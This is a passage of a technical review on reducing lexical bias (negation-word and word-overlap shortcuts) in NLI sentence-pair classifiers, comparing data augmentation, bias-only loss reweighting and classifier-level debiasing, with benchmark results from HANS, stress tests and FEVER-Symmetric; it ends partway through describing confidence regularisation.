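# Reducing lexical bias in sentence-pair classifiers: debiasing the embeddings, the training data or the prediction layer

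## Lexical shortcuts and the places where a classifier can be changed

A sentence-pair classifier takes two sentences and labels the relation between them. The most studied task is natural language inference (NLI), in which the model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. Many of these classifiers get part of their accuracy from which words occur, or from how many words the two sentences share, even though the right label depends on what the sentences mean. This reliance is called lexical bias. Researchers have tried to reduce it in the training data, in the vectors that represent single words, and in the last part of the model, which produces the label. Zhou and Bansal (2020) compared these three interventions in a single experiment in *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases*.

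### Natural language inference and its datasets

The labels are easiest to tell apart on a single premise, such as this one from *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018): "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." It entails "There are at least three people on a loading dock", since one woman and two men make three. It is neutral towards "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family", which may or may not be her reason. It contradicts "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

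The example comes from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). About 2,500 crowdworkers saw the captions of photographs, without the photographs. For each caption they wrote three new ones: one definitely true of the scene, one that might be true, and one definitely false. This produced 570,152 labelled pairs, roughly a hundred times as many as any comparable resource at the time.

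Photo captions are short and describe concrete scenes. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, wanted more varied language, so they built the Multi-Genre corpus (MNLI, also written MultiNLI). Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses for its 433,000 pairs in much the same way as for SNLI, but the premises come from ten genres, including telephone conversations, government reports, travel guides and fiction. Only five genres appear in the training set, so the development and test data are divided into a "matched" part from those five and a "mismatched" part from the other five. The three labels are about equally common in both SNLI and MNLI, so a model that always gave the same answer would be right about a third of the time.

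### Two lexical biases

Writing three hypotheses for every premise is repetitive, and crowdworkers fall into habits, such as negating the premise to quickly write something false or leaving words out of it to quickly write something true. To measure how well these habits predict the label, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It correctly labeled 67.0% of the SNLI test set and 53.9% of the matched MNLI test set, compared with 34.3% and 35.4% for always guessing the most frequent label. Some of the habits may come from the instructions. The SNLI guidelines gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a true caption for two running dogs, and "animal" and "outdoors" were both among the five words most strongly associated with entailment.

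Contradiction-word bias occurs when a model predicts contradiction because the hypothesis contains a negation word such as "not", "no" or "never". *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) reports that 76% of MNLI hypotheses with a negation word are contradictions, against 30% of those without one. The strength of the cue varies considerably from word to word. Zhou and Bansal put the share of contradictions at only 45.3% for "not", which makes it one of the weaker cues. For "never", *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports an odds ratio of 2.86, so the odds of contradiction are almost three times as high with the word as without it.

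A model with word-overlap bias predicts entailment because the two sentences share most of their words. In SNLI, Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. For MNLI, *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) counts 2,158 training pairs that support the rule "if every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, answer entailment" and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model can fit them by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first.

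A correlation in the data does not prove that a trained model uses it. The evidence that models do use these cues comes from experiments on the models themselves:

- Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, sorted a sample of 100 errors that a leading sentence-encoder model had made on matched MNLI examples. They put 29% down to word overlap and 13% to negation.
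- Nie, Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Analyzing Compositionality-Sensitivity of NLI Models*, trained a strong model of the period, ESIM, on sentences with the words shuffled. Its accuracy on the matched MNLI development set, with normal word order, fell only from 76.2% to 73.7%. They also made new pairs by swapping the subject and object of a sentence. Ordinary ESIM, trained on SNLI, labelled 96.4% of these as entailment, and human judges 2%.
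- Ravuru and Srivastava edited suspected cues out of MNLI pairs while keeping the relation between the sentences, then measured how far the prediction moved. Of ten cues, the pretrained language model BERT relied on nine and its successor RoBERTa on six.

Other sentence-pair tasks have similar cues. In paraphrase detection, where the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing, shared words are an obvious shortcut to "yes". In fact verification, the pair is a claim and a piece of evidence, which may support the claim, refute it or leave it open. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT on only the claims in FEVER, a widely used fact-verification dataset. It reached 61.7% accuracy without the evidence, compared with a majority baseline of 33.3%. Negation is again much of the reason, as 83% of the occurrences of "did not"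 in the training claims go with the label "refutes".

### Inside a sentence-pair classifier

The easiest architecture to divide into parts is one that encodes the two sentences separately. It first looks up each word's embedding, a vector of typically a few hundred numbers that represents the word at the model's input. A sentence encoder then turns each sentence's sequence of embeddings into one vector, h1 for the premise and h2 for the hypothesis.

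An encoder can simply add up a sentence's word vectors. One of the baselines Williams and colleagues tested does this, and it reached 64.8% on matched MNLI even though it cannot tell "The actor paid the judge" from "The judge paid the actor". Addition ignores word order, so both sentences get the same vector. The BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the sentence word by word in both directions, is more capable and can in principle keep track of who paid whom.

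The next step combines the two sentence vectors into a pair representation:

m = [h1; h2; h1 − h2; h1 ⊙ h2]

The semicolons join the four pieces end to end, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Sentence vectors of length d therefore give a pair representation of length 4d. The prediction layer, usually a small feed-forward network, turns m into a score for each label, and a softmax function converts the scores to probabilities. Debiasing at the "classifier level" refers to debiasing this prediction layer.

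The formula shows why the two biases may call for different remedies. A contradiction word can be detectable from h2 alone, and a prediction layer that gives this signal enough weight can classify the pair without the premise. Overlap depends on both sentences, so no single word's embedding encodes it. When the sentences share most of their words, h1 − h2 tends to be small, and the prediction layer can learn to treat a small difference as a sign of entailment.

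BERT and similar models instead process the two sentences together. Schuster and colleagues, for instance, gave BERT the claim and the evidence as one sequence with a delimiter between them. At every layer, attention lets the vector for each word draw on the words of both sentences, so most of the comparison happens before the prediction layer. Zhou and Bansal applied their prediction-layer method only to classifiers with separate sentence encoders because, in their view, cross-attention models do not learn a single rich vector that could be constrained in the same way.

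Interventions against lexical bias enter at five points:

| Where | What the intervention does |
|---|---|
| Training data | Adds or repeats examples in which the cue points to the wrong label |
| Training loss | Gives less weight to examples that a bias-only model, a deliberately weak model that can learn only the shortcut, already gets right |
| Word embeddings | Trains them so that an auxiliary predictor fails to recover the label, by flipping the sign of that predictor's gradient (gradient reversal) |
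| Prediction layer, during training | Subtracts from its outputs whatever is a linear function of the outputs of a model that ignores word order (orthogonal projection) |
| Prediction layer, after training | Refits only the last layer on data in which the cue no longer predicts the label |

Some papers also call the pair representation m an embedding, which can be confusing because changing m is a different intervention from changing the vector of a single word.

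### Tests on which the shortcut fails

In-distribution accuracy (accuracy on test data from the same source as the training data) cannot reveal a lexical shortcut, because the same crowdworker habits shaped both sets. Researchers have therefore built test sets on which the shortcut gives wrong answers.

HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), by McCoy and colleagues, tests for reliance on word overlap and two narrower versions of it. Under the overlap rule, a premise entails any sentence made from its words, so "The doctors visited the lawyer" wrongly entails "The lawyer visited the doctors". The subsequence rule covers only unbroken stretches of the premise, such as "The lawyer danced" in "The senator near the lawyer danced". The constituent rule covers only complete grammatical units, such as "The actor slept" in "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist". Each rule gives the right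 answer on five sentence templates and the wrong answer on five others. With 1,000 examples per template, the dataset has 30,000 examples.

HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and a prediction of "neutral" or "contradiction" counts as non-entailment. Chance is 50%, and a model that always answers "entailment" also scores 50%, so the average alone is a poor guide. The four models that McCoy and colleagues tested, including BERT, were almost always right where the rule gives the correct label, and their accuracy was mostly below 10% where it doesn't.

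The NLI stress tests of Naik and colleagues alter the MNLI development set by adding a tautology to every hypothesis. The tautology doesn't change whether the hypothesis follows from the premise or contradicts it, so the labels stay the same. The negation test adds "and false is not true", which introduces a word associated with contradiction. The word-overlap test adds "and true is true", which lowers the share of words the two sentences have in common and so biases a model that relies on overlap away from entailment. In HANS, by contrast, overlap is high and biases such a model toward entailment. The added phrases are odd English, but human annotators gave the original label to 91% of the word-overlap examples they checked. The accuracy of the best model on ordinary MNLI data dropped from 74.2% to 47.2% on the matched word-overlap test and to 39.5% on the negation test.

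To build FEVER-Symmetric, a test set for fact verification, Schuster and colleagues took 239 claim-evidence pairs and wrote a second pair for each, with the same label but a contrary fact. If the original claim and evidence both describe Tim Roth as an English actor, the new claim and evidence both describe him as an American one. Pairing each original claim with the new evidence, and each new claim with the original evidence, gives two more pairs with the opposite label, for a total of 956 pairs. Every claim occurs once with "supports" and once with "refutes", so a model that ignores the evidence can do no better than chance. BERT scored 86.2% on the supported and refuted claims of the ordinary development set and 58.3% on the new pairs. Scores from different papers may not refer to the same test set. *ProoFVer* (2021), which presents a fact-checking system based on logical proofs, describes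 a version with 1,420 examples, 708 for development and 712 for testing.

Worst-group accuracy takes another approach and uses unaltered MNLI pairs. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided them by label and by whether the hypothesis contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". That makes six groups, and Izmailov and colleagues list their sizes in the training set:

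| Label | No negation word | Negation word |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 57,498 | 11,158 |
| Entailment | 67,376 | 1,521 |
| Neutral | 66,630 | 1,992 |

The metric is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any of the six groups. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) defines the worst-group error of a model f as the maximum over groups g of the probability that f(x) ≠ y for an example (x, y) from g. Worst-group accuracy is one minus that error. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss (1/n) Σ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ) over the n training examples. Entailments with a negation word make up 0.7% of the data, so a model can fail on many of them while barely raising that average. With ordinary training, the BERT model of Sagawa and colleagues had an average accuracy of 82.5% and a worst-group accuracy of 65.7%.

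Two details affect how comparable such figures are. The standard matched development set has 10,000 pairs, of which only about 70 would be entailments with a negation word, so a single example could move that group's accuracy by more than a percentage point. Sagawa and colleagues avoided this by pooling the training and development data and splitting them again into 50% for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing. Their word list also leaves out "not", while the negation stress test adds "not" to every hypothesis, so worst-group accuracy and the stress test measure reliance on different words.

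### The set-up of the 2020 experiment

Zhou and Bansal used a classifier that encodes the two sentences separately, as described above. Its word embeddings started from GloVe, a set of pretrained 300-dimensional word vectors, and its encoder was a three-layer BiLSTM with shortcut connections between layers. They trained it on MNLI and measured overall performance by accuracy on the matched development set.

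They also built two balanced test sets from MNLI, each with 550 examples that follow the bias and 550 that go against it. For contradiction-word bias, they chose pairs whose hypothesis contains "not", "no", "any", "never" or "anything" and whose premise has no negation word, so that the cue came from the crowdworker who wrote the hypothesis. Because "not" is a weak cue by itself, they kept pairs with "not" only if the two sentences also had many words in common. The development set had too few non-contradictions of this kind, so they moved some from the training set. For word-overlap bias, they ranked pairs by Jaccard distance, which is one minus the fraction of the pair's distinct words that appear in both sentences. They took the 550 entailments and the 550 non-entailments with the smallest distance.

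The stress tests were a second source of evidence. The original negation test adds only "not", so an extended version, Stress*, adds a similar phrase for each of the other four words, such as "and false is never true".

On each set they reported accuracy overall and on the examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. They write the second figure Acc_hr, and "hard-half accuracy" is a convenient name for it, although only the balanced sets split into equal halves. Before any debiasing, the classifier scored 69.8% on ordinary MNLI data and as follows on the four bias tests:

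| Test set | Hard half | Accuracy, all | Accuracy, hard half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction words, balanced | Non-contradictions | 70.5% | 45.7% |
| Contradiction words, Stress* | Non-contradictions | 50.9% | 38.7% |
| Word overlap, balanced | Non-entailments | 76.3% | 59.4% |
| Word overlap, stress test | Entailments | 58.2% | 37.6% |

In the first row, the overall score of 70.5% averages two very different results. The score is 45.7% on the non-contradictions, which implies about 95% on the contradictions because the two halves are equal in size.

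All these figures are means over five training runs. The standard deviation of hard-half accuracy was 0.8 points on the balanced overlap set and 9.6 on the overlap stress test, so a gain of a few points is much stronger evidence of improvement on the balanced set. Zhou and Bansal also tuned their hyperparameters on the mismatched half of the stress tests, which contains the same added phrases as the matched half. The balanced sets are the cleaner measure because they were not used for tuning.

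## The case for changing the training data

If most MNLI hypotheses that contain "never" are contradictions, a model can lower its training error by predicting contradiction whenever the word appears. Researchers who favour changing the training data see the data as the source of the problem and correct it there, so the model and its loss function can stay as they are. Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, count this as an advantage of their method, since anyone can train an ordinary model on the repaired dataset.

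Collecting more data in the same way would not reduce the bias. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) shows why with a simple model of a biased annotator and a task with two labels. The annotator draws examples from an unbiased source but discards, with probability r, each example in which a certain word appears with the label the annotator does not associate with it. Among the remaining examples that contain the word, the share with the favoured label is 1/(2 − r), which rises from one half when r is 0 to 1 when r is 1. This share does not depend on the size of the dataset, so a larger dataset from the same annotators has the same skew. Reducing the skew requires adding, deleting or rewriting particular examples, and the results depend heavily on which ones.

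### Repetition and appended phrases

Zhou and Bansal tried two inexpensive ways of doing this, each with 500, 20,000 and 50,000 added examples.

One approach was to repeat counterexamples already in MNLI, chosen by much the same criteria as the hard halves of the balanced test sets. There may be too few such pairs to balance the training set, so the same ones were added repeatedly.

The other approach was to create synthetic training examples the same way the stress tests were built, by adding the same phrases, such as "and false is not true", to the end of the hypothesis.

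The table gives hard-half accuracy, in percent, for the BiLSTM classifier and BERT. Each cell with three figures lists the results for 500, 20,000 and 50,000 added examples.

| Model and test set | No added data | Repeated examples | Appended phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, contradiction words, balanced | 45.7 | 46.3 / 49.0 / 47.9 | 45.7 / 45.9 / 47.1 |
| BiLSTM, contradiction words, Stress* | 38.7 | 40.2 / 40.2 / 42.1 | 65.8 / 68.3 / 68.4 |
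| BiLSTM, overlap, balanced | 59.4 | 61.5 / 64.1 / 64.7 | 61.3 / 58.8 / 58.6 |
| BiLSTM, overlap, stress test | 37.6 | 31.0 / 37.3 / 29.5 | 66.2 / 72.9 / 72.0 |
| BERT, contradiction words, balanced | 71.2 | 70.7 / 70.6 / 70.2 | 71.9 / 71.2 / 71.5 |
| BERT, contradiction words, Stress* | 41.9 | 42.4 / 41.7 / 43.2 | 81.9 / 83.2 / 83.0 |
| BERT, overlap, balanced | 87.0 | 87.9 / 87.2 / 87.5 | 87.0 / 86.7 / 87.5 |
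| BERT, overlap, stress test | 6.5 | 7.4 / 7.6 / 5.9 | 82.4 / 83.8 / 83.8 |

Training on examples with the appended phrases greatly improved performance on the stress tests, but on the balanced sets, which contain only natural hypotheses, the shortcut remained almost as strong as before. Both models got most of their stress-test gain from the first 500 examples, a tiny fraction of MNLI. The training phrases are the same as the test phrases and appear in the same position, so the easiest thing for a model to learn is that these particular endings carry no information. A model can learn that and still treat a "never" that a crowdworker wrote as a sign of contradiction. Zhou and Bansal attribute the small effect on the balanced sets to the simplicity of their generation rules and suggest that more natural and diverse synthetic data might do better.

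Repetition has a different weakness. It adds no new sentences. For contradiction words, its best gain on the balanced set was 3.3 points, but the undebiased classifier's results already had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across runs. The gain on the balanced overlap set is more convincing, at 5.3 points against a standard deviation of 0.8, though the classifier's accuracy was still almost 12 points lower on the hard half than on the whole set. BERT gained nothing from repetition. It had little left to gain on the balanced overlap set, but on contradiction words its hard-half accuracy was 13 points below its overall accuracy, and repetition did not close that gap.

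With either method, accuracy on ordinary MNLI data fell by at most 0.7 points for the BiLSTM and did not fall for BERT. Zhou and Bansal conclude that simple additions from currently available resources cannot fully debias a model. This does not rule out other changes to the data, and later work has tested better data.

### Teaching word order with a few hundred examples

Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, considered two explanations for BERT's failures on HANS. BERT might lack the necessary knowledge of syntax, or it might have that knowledge but not use it because so few MNLI examples make word order matter. If the second explanation is right, training on a few examples of one construction should also improve performance on others.

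Their most effective method swaps subject and object. From the MNLI hypothesis "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" it produces a new pair, with that sentence as the premise and "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" as the hypothesis. The label is "neutral". The two sentences have nearly the same words, so the overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer. Min and colleagues added 101, 405 or 1,215 of these pairs to the training set and averaged over 15 runs for each size. This is BERT's accuracy, in percent, on the HANS examples where overlap wrongly suggests entailment:

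| Construction | No added data | 101 pairs | 405 pairs | 1,215 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 19 | 53 | 100 | 100 |
| Prepositional phrase | 41 | 61 | 81 | 89 |
| Relative clause | 33 | 53 | 77 | 83 |
| Conjunction | 45 | 59 | 69 | 81 |
| Passive | 1 | 4 | 29 | 13 |
| All five | 28 | 46 | 71 | 73 |

Only the first row resembles the added pairs, so the gains on relative clauses and prepositional phrases are good evidence that BERT learned more than a template and already had some of the syntax it needed. Passives are the exception, and Min and colleagues suspect that pretraining gives BERT only weak knowledge of them. A control that shuffled the words of both sentences and assigned a random label brought no reliable gain, so the improvement depends on edits that respect grammar.

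Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%, but on the HANS overlap examples where entailment is the right answer, it fell from 96% to 77%. BERT now predicted "entailment" less often when the words matched, even where that was correct. Gains were small on the narrower subsequence and constituent rules, where accuracy on the hard examples stayed at or below 25%. Over the whole of HANS, accuracy rose only from 57% to 62% with the largest set.

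### Generated datasets

Wu and colleagues used a language model, rather than a rule for one construction, to generate hundreds of thousands of new pairs, then filtered out those that would strengthen a shortcut. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to write a premise, a label and a hypothesis, in that order, and penalised it for hypotheses that would fit a wrong label. A separate classifier then removed pairs for which it had little confidence in the intended label.

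The filter uses a statistic from Gardner and colleagues. For a feature x that occurs in n examples, and a label l that should go with a third of them,

z = (p̂(l|x) − 1/3) / √((1/3)(2/3)/n)

where p̂(l|x) is the observed share of those examples with label l. A word with 40% contradictions has a z of about 1.3 if it occurs 90 times and about 4.2 if it occurs 900 times, so a mild skew in a common word counts for as much as a severe one in a rare word. The features are single words, word pairs, hypothesis length, the ratio of the two sentence lengths, word overlap, and the predictions of a model that sees only the hypothesis. The filter builds the dataset batch by batch. At each step it finds the most skewed features for each label in the data accepted so far and rejects new pairs that would add to the skew.

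GPT-2 had also learned the shortcuts. The filter rejected about 85% of its SNLI-style output, and Wu and colleagues had to train GPT-2 further to avoid generating such pairs. They then built several datasets. One adds the generated pairs that passed the filter to all the original data, and another filters the original data as well. The table gives BERT's accuracy, in percent, when trained on each of these versions of MNLI. The "hard" test examples are those that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong.

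| Training data | Matched MNLI test | Matched MNLI, hard | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MNLI | 84.1 | 75.9 | 54.4 |
| Original plus filtered new pairs | 85.1 | 78.6 | 62.6 |
| Filtered original plus filtered new pairs | 83.4 | 79.2 | 67.7 |

Filtering the original data gives the better HANS result but lowers ordinary accuracy a little. The drop was larger on SNLI, where accuracy fell from 90.5% to 88.1% overall but rose from 80.3% to 82.8% on the hard examples. HANS scores also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 2.6 to 5.9 points. Stronger models benefit less. RoBERTa-large gained 2.9 points on HANS and only 0.3 on the hard matched examples, where it already scored 85.4%. The repaired data also helped when combined with a bias-only model. BERT trained with such a model scored 63.4% on HANS with the original data and 68.8% with the version that adds filtered pairs.

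By late 2025, researchers could use a large language model (LLM) to edit examples one at a time. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) first searches SNLI for two-word phrases that are strongly associated with one label. The score of a phrase w for a label l is log(count(w, l)) · log(P(l|w)/P(l)). Taking the logarithm of the count keeps very common phrases such as "in the" from dominating the list. The highest-scoring phrase for contradiction is "nobody is", and every SNLI hypothesis that contains it is labeled a contradiction.

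For each sampled example, an LLM then edits the premise slightly so that the label changes while the hypothesis stays the same. If the premise says that two boys are jumping on a trampoline and the hypothesis is "The boys are outside", the LLM can move the trampoline inside. Two LLM judges have to accept the edit. As in FEVER-Symmetric, each hypothesis now occurs with two different labels. In the resulting test set, exactly half of the examples whose hypothesis contains "nobody is" are contradictions.

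Román Jaimes fine-tuned ELECTRA-Small, a compact pretrained model, on 14,631 original examples and their 14,631 counterfactuals. Accuracy on ordinary SNLI data fell from 89.4% to 84.1%, but only to 88.4% when training also included an equal number of ordinary SNLI pairs, randomly resampled each epoch. Consistency, the share of original-and-counterfactual pairs where the model labels both examples correctly, rose from 63.5% to 81.0% with or without the added SNLI data.

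The size of that gain warrants some caution, for much the same reason as the stress-test gains of 2020. The same procedure generated both the training and the test counterfactuals. It also never produces a neutral counterfactual, so a model could score better by learning to answer "neutral" less often. Román Jaimes reports no results on HANS or any other independently created test set.

LLMs can also introduce shortcuts. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave the original SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all old models by then, and left the output unfiltered. A BERT classifier that saw only the hypotheses reached between 86% and 96% accuracy on the new datasets, compared with 72% on SNLI. GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, mostly to contradict a premise about some other activity. Keeping the hypothesis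 fixed, as Román Jaimes does, prevents this failure because the LLM never writes a hypothesis, but the LLM could still write premises containing words that give away the label.

### Can a dataset ever be balanced?

A more general objection is that there are too many correlations to remove. Gardner and colleagues argue that in a language-understanding task no single word should carry any information about the label, because its effect always depends on context. They call tasks that meet this condition competency problems, and SNLI is far from being one. Even with a very strict significance threshold, they found many words that correlate with a label, and the word with the highest z-score for "neutral" is as ordinary as "for" or "to". These mild correlations also affect models. When Gardner and colleagues gave an SNLI-trained model single-word inputs, its average probability for a label was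 8 to 15 points higher for the 50 words most associated with that label than for the 50 least associated.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing single words does not remove all spurious correlations. Suppose a sentiment dataset has four examples: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word occurs once with each label, so the single words are balanced. A model can still memorise the word pairs, and if it has learned that "very good" means positive, it will get "not very good" wrong. Balancing the pairs as well would require adding each of them with the opposite label, which would leave nothing to learn. In general, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text removes all signal. Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that anyone can find a level of balancing that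 removes the spurious correlations but keeps the useful ones.

They also question whether a fully balanced dataset is desirable. Readers constantly rely on what is usually true, for instance that people are happy to receive a gift, and full balancing would keep models from learning such defaults. They would prefer to include more negation, sarcasm and metaphor in training data, let models abstain, and do less fine-tuning on large datasets.

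This is a strong argument against hoping for a dataset with no shortcuts, but a weaker one against repairing the worst of them. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can improve generalisation. Two other papers dispute that every correlation between a word and a label is equally bad. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) argues that a correlation is especially troubling when changing the feature would not change the label, because such correlations often fail to carry over to other domains. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) adds that in language tasks the label usually does depend on the feature. For example, deleting "not" from a hypothesis often changes the right answer, so a good classifier has to read the word together with the premise. Counterfactuals that put the same negated hypothesis under two labels train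 the classifier to do this.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, works out what a partial repair achieves in a simplified linear model with two labels. Each cue has a strength, and so does the genuine signal. The model classifies an example correctly if the genuine signal, plus the unrepaired shortcuts that happen to point the right way, outweighs the unrepaired shortcuts that point the wrong way. Say that the genuine signal has strength 1.5, overlap 2 and negation 1. Take examples on which overlap misleads and negation helps:

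- With no repair, the balance is 1.5 − 2 + 1 = 0.5, and the model is right.
- If the data neutralise only negation, the balance is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, and the model is now wrong.
- If the data neutralise only overlap, the balance is 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. Even where negation misleads, it is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so the model is right on every group.

Accuracy on the worst group can never fall as the repair covers more shortcuts, but accuracy on other groups can fall along the way. The example also shows that the data need not be perfectly balanced, as long as the genuine signal outweighs the remaining shortcuts. The order of repair matters, and the strongest shortcut should be removed first. In MNLI, removing the negation shortcut before the overlap shortcut could do harm. About half of the counterexamples to the overlap rule have a negation in the premise that the hypothesis lacks, so a model that stops using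 negation as a cue could get more of them wrong.

Alavi's analysis also gives a limit on the share of bad edits a dataset can contain, meaning edits that change the real relation between the sentences but keep the old label. If the genuine signal agrees with the label in a share p of training examples, and the only unrepaired shortcut agrees with it in a share ρ, the limit is (p − ρ)/(2p − 1). For p = 0.95 and ρ = 0.9 this is 5.6%, and with no shortcut left unrepaired it is 50%. For comparison, Proebsting and Poliak disagreed with the intended label of 5.7% of the GPT-4 pairs they checked and 16.3% of the Mistral pairs, though also with 7.3% of the SNLI pairs. The formula assumes that shortcuts are independent of one another given the label, which is not true of words in real sentences. It implies that checking the quality of generated data matters most when the repair is incomplete.

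### What the researcher has to know beforehand

Zhou and Bansal have a second complaint about data repair, which is that someone must know the bias before correcting it. Balancing "not" does nothing for "also", which makes models lean towards "neutral", and they consider it impractical to go through every such word by hand. The complaint fits their own two methods well. Later ones need less specific knowledge:

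| Method | What the researcher has to specify |
|---|---|
| Repeated counterexamples (Zhou and Bansal) | The individual words, or a measure of overlap |
| Appended phrases (Zhou and Bansal) | The individual words and a phrase for each, or a phrase that lowers overlap |
| Subject-object swaps (Min and colleagues) | A construction on which the shortcut fails |
| Generation and filtering (Wu and colleagues) | The kinds of feature to measure, such as words, lengths and overlap |
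| LLM counterfactuals (Román Jaimes) | The kind of feature to search for, here two-word phrases |

With the last two methods, a program finds the individual words. A shortcut of a kind that nobody thought to measure still gets through.

Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, avoid naming even the kind of feature. They train a small model, TinyBERT, and treat the training examples it gets wrong as the ones that go against the shortcuts. Then, instead of writing new sentences, they blend the main model's internal representations. For each example that TinyBERT gets right, they pick a random one with the same label that it gets wrong, and train on

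z = (1 − λ) · f(xᵢ) + λ · f(xⱼ)

where f is the encoder, xᵢ the easy example, xⱼ the hard one, and λ a random number between 0 and 0.5. They describe this as a form of implicit data augmentation. With BERT trained on MNLI, it raised out-of-distribution accuracy from 62.4% to 75.6% and stress-test accuracy from 62.9% to 66.5%, while in-distribution accuracy went from 84.9% to 84.6%. The method depends on TinyBERT's errors being a good guide to where the shortcuts fail. Some of them may simply be difficult or mislabelled examples.

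## The case for reweighting examples with a bias-only model

Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller use the mistakes of a small model to decide which examples to blend. An older group of methods leaves the data and the architecture unchanged and uses a weak model to correct the training loss. Examples that the weak model already solves count less in the main model's loss. If word overlap alone is enough to label a pair as entailment, the main model gains little by learning to rely on overlap too, and can lower its loss more by learning from pairs on which overlap fails.

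He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, argue that neither collecting better data nor removing suspect words would be enough. Training sentences almost always come from a different source than the sentences a model is later used on, and deleting a word such as "not" can destroy the meaning of a sentence. They think training should instead keep the word and correct its link to the label. Because only the loss changes, the correction works with any architecture, including BERT, to which Zhou and Bansal did not apply their prediction-layer method. *DBR* (2025), which masks shortcut words instead, still listed these methods as the main earlier approaches.

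### Building the weak model

A bias-only model should do well on the training data and badly wherever the shortcut fails. If researchers know the shortcut, they can give the model only the features that express it. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) does this for word overlap, using a linear classifier trained on five features. Three record whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise, whether all its words occur in the premise, and what percentage do. The other two are the average and the maximum embedding distance between each premise word and the closest hypothesis word. The classifier has to give "neutral" and "contradiction" the same probability, so it can learn only to separate entailment from the rest.

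Another option is to withhold part of the input. He et al. trained one bias-only model on the hypotheses alone, which captures contradiction words and similar patterns. They also trained a bag-of-words sub-model, which sees the words of both sentences but not their order, and a third model with hand-made features for overlap, negation and length. On matched MNLI, the hypothesis-only model reached 52.5%, the bag-of-words sub-model 66.1% and the hand-made one 65.4%. A higher score is not necessarily better, because the words of two sentences are also real evidence of what the sentences mean. A bag-of-words sub-model therefore solves some examples for legitimate reasons, and those examples also count less when the main model is trained.

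Neither approach works if nobody knows what the shortcut is. In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) start from the observation that networks tend to learn simple cues first. They trained BERT on a version of MNLI with an artificial cue added. Early in training, its accuracy was 100% on test examples where the cue was right and almost 0% where it was wrong. A copy of the main model trained on very little data can therefore serve as the bias-only model. For MNLI, they trained the copy on 2,000 examples for three epochs. They chose these settings so that its accuracy on the remaining training examples was between 60% and 70%, with over 90% of its predictions made at a confidence above 0.9. High confidence is useful because a bias-only model with low confidence would change the loss of every example by about the same amount.

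### Four ways to correct the loss

Let p_b(y) be the probability that the bias-only model gives the correct (gold) label y, and p_m(y) the probability that the main model gives it. Ordinary training minimises −log p_m(y).

**Example reweighting** multiplies the loss by one minus the bias-only model's probability for the gold label:

−(1 − p_b(y)) · log p_m(y)

**Product of experts** combines the two models and computes the loss on the combination, while updating only the main model:

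p̂ = softmax(log p_b + log p_m), with loss −log p̂(y)

Clark et al. call this the bias product, and He et al. arrived at the same formula by training the main model to fit what the bias-only model leaves unexplained.

**Debiased focal loss** comes from Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2020), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*. It raises the weight to a power:

−(1 − p_b(y))^γ · log p_m(y)

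With γ = 1, this is example reweighting. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues use γ = 2, which reduces the weight of easy examples more sharply. They also train both models at the same time, but the bias-only model's own loss doesn't update the shared parameters.

**Confidence regularisation**, from Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, changes the target instead of the weight. A teacher, identical in architecture to the main model, first goes through ordinary training and gives each label j a probability p_t(j). These probabilities are then flattened according to how easy the example is for the bias-only model:

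s(j) = p_t(j)^(1 − β) / Σₖ p_t(k)^(1 − β), where β = p_b(y)

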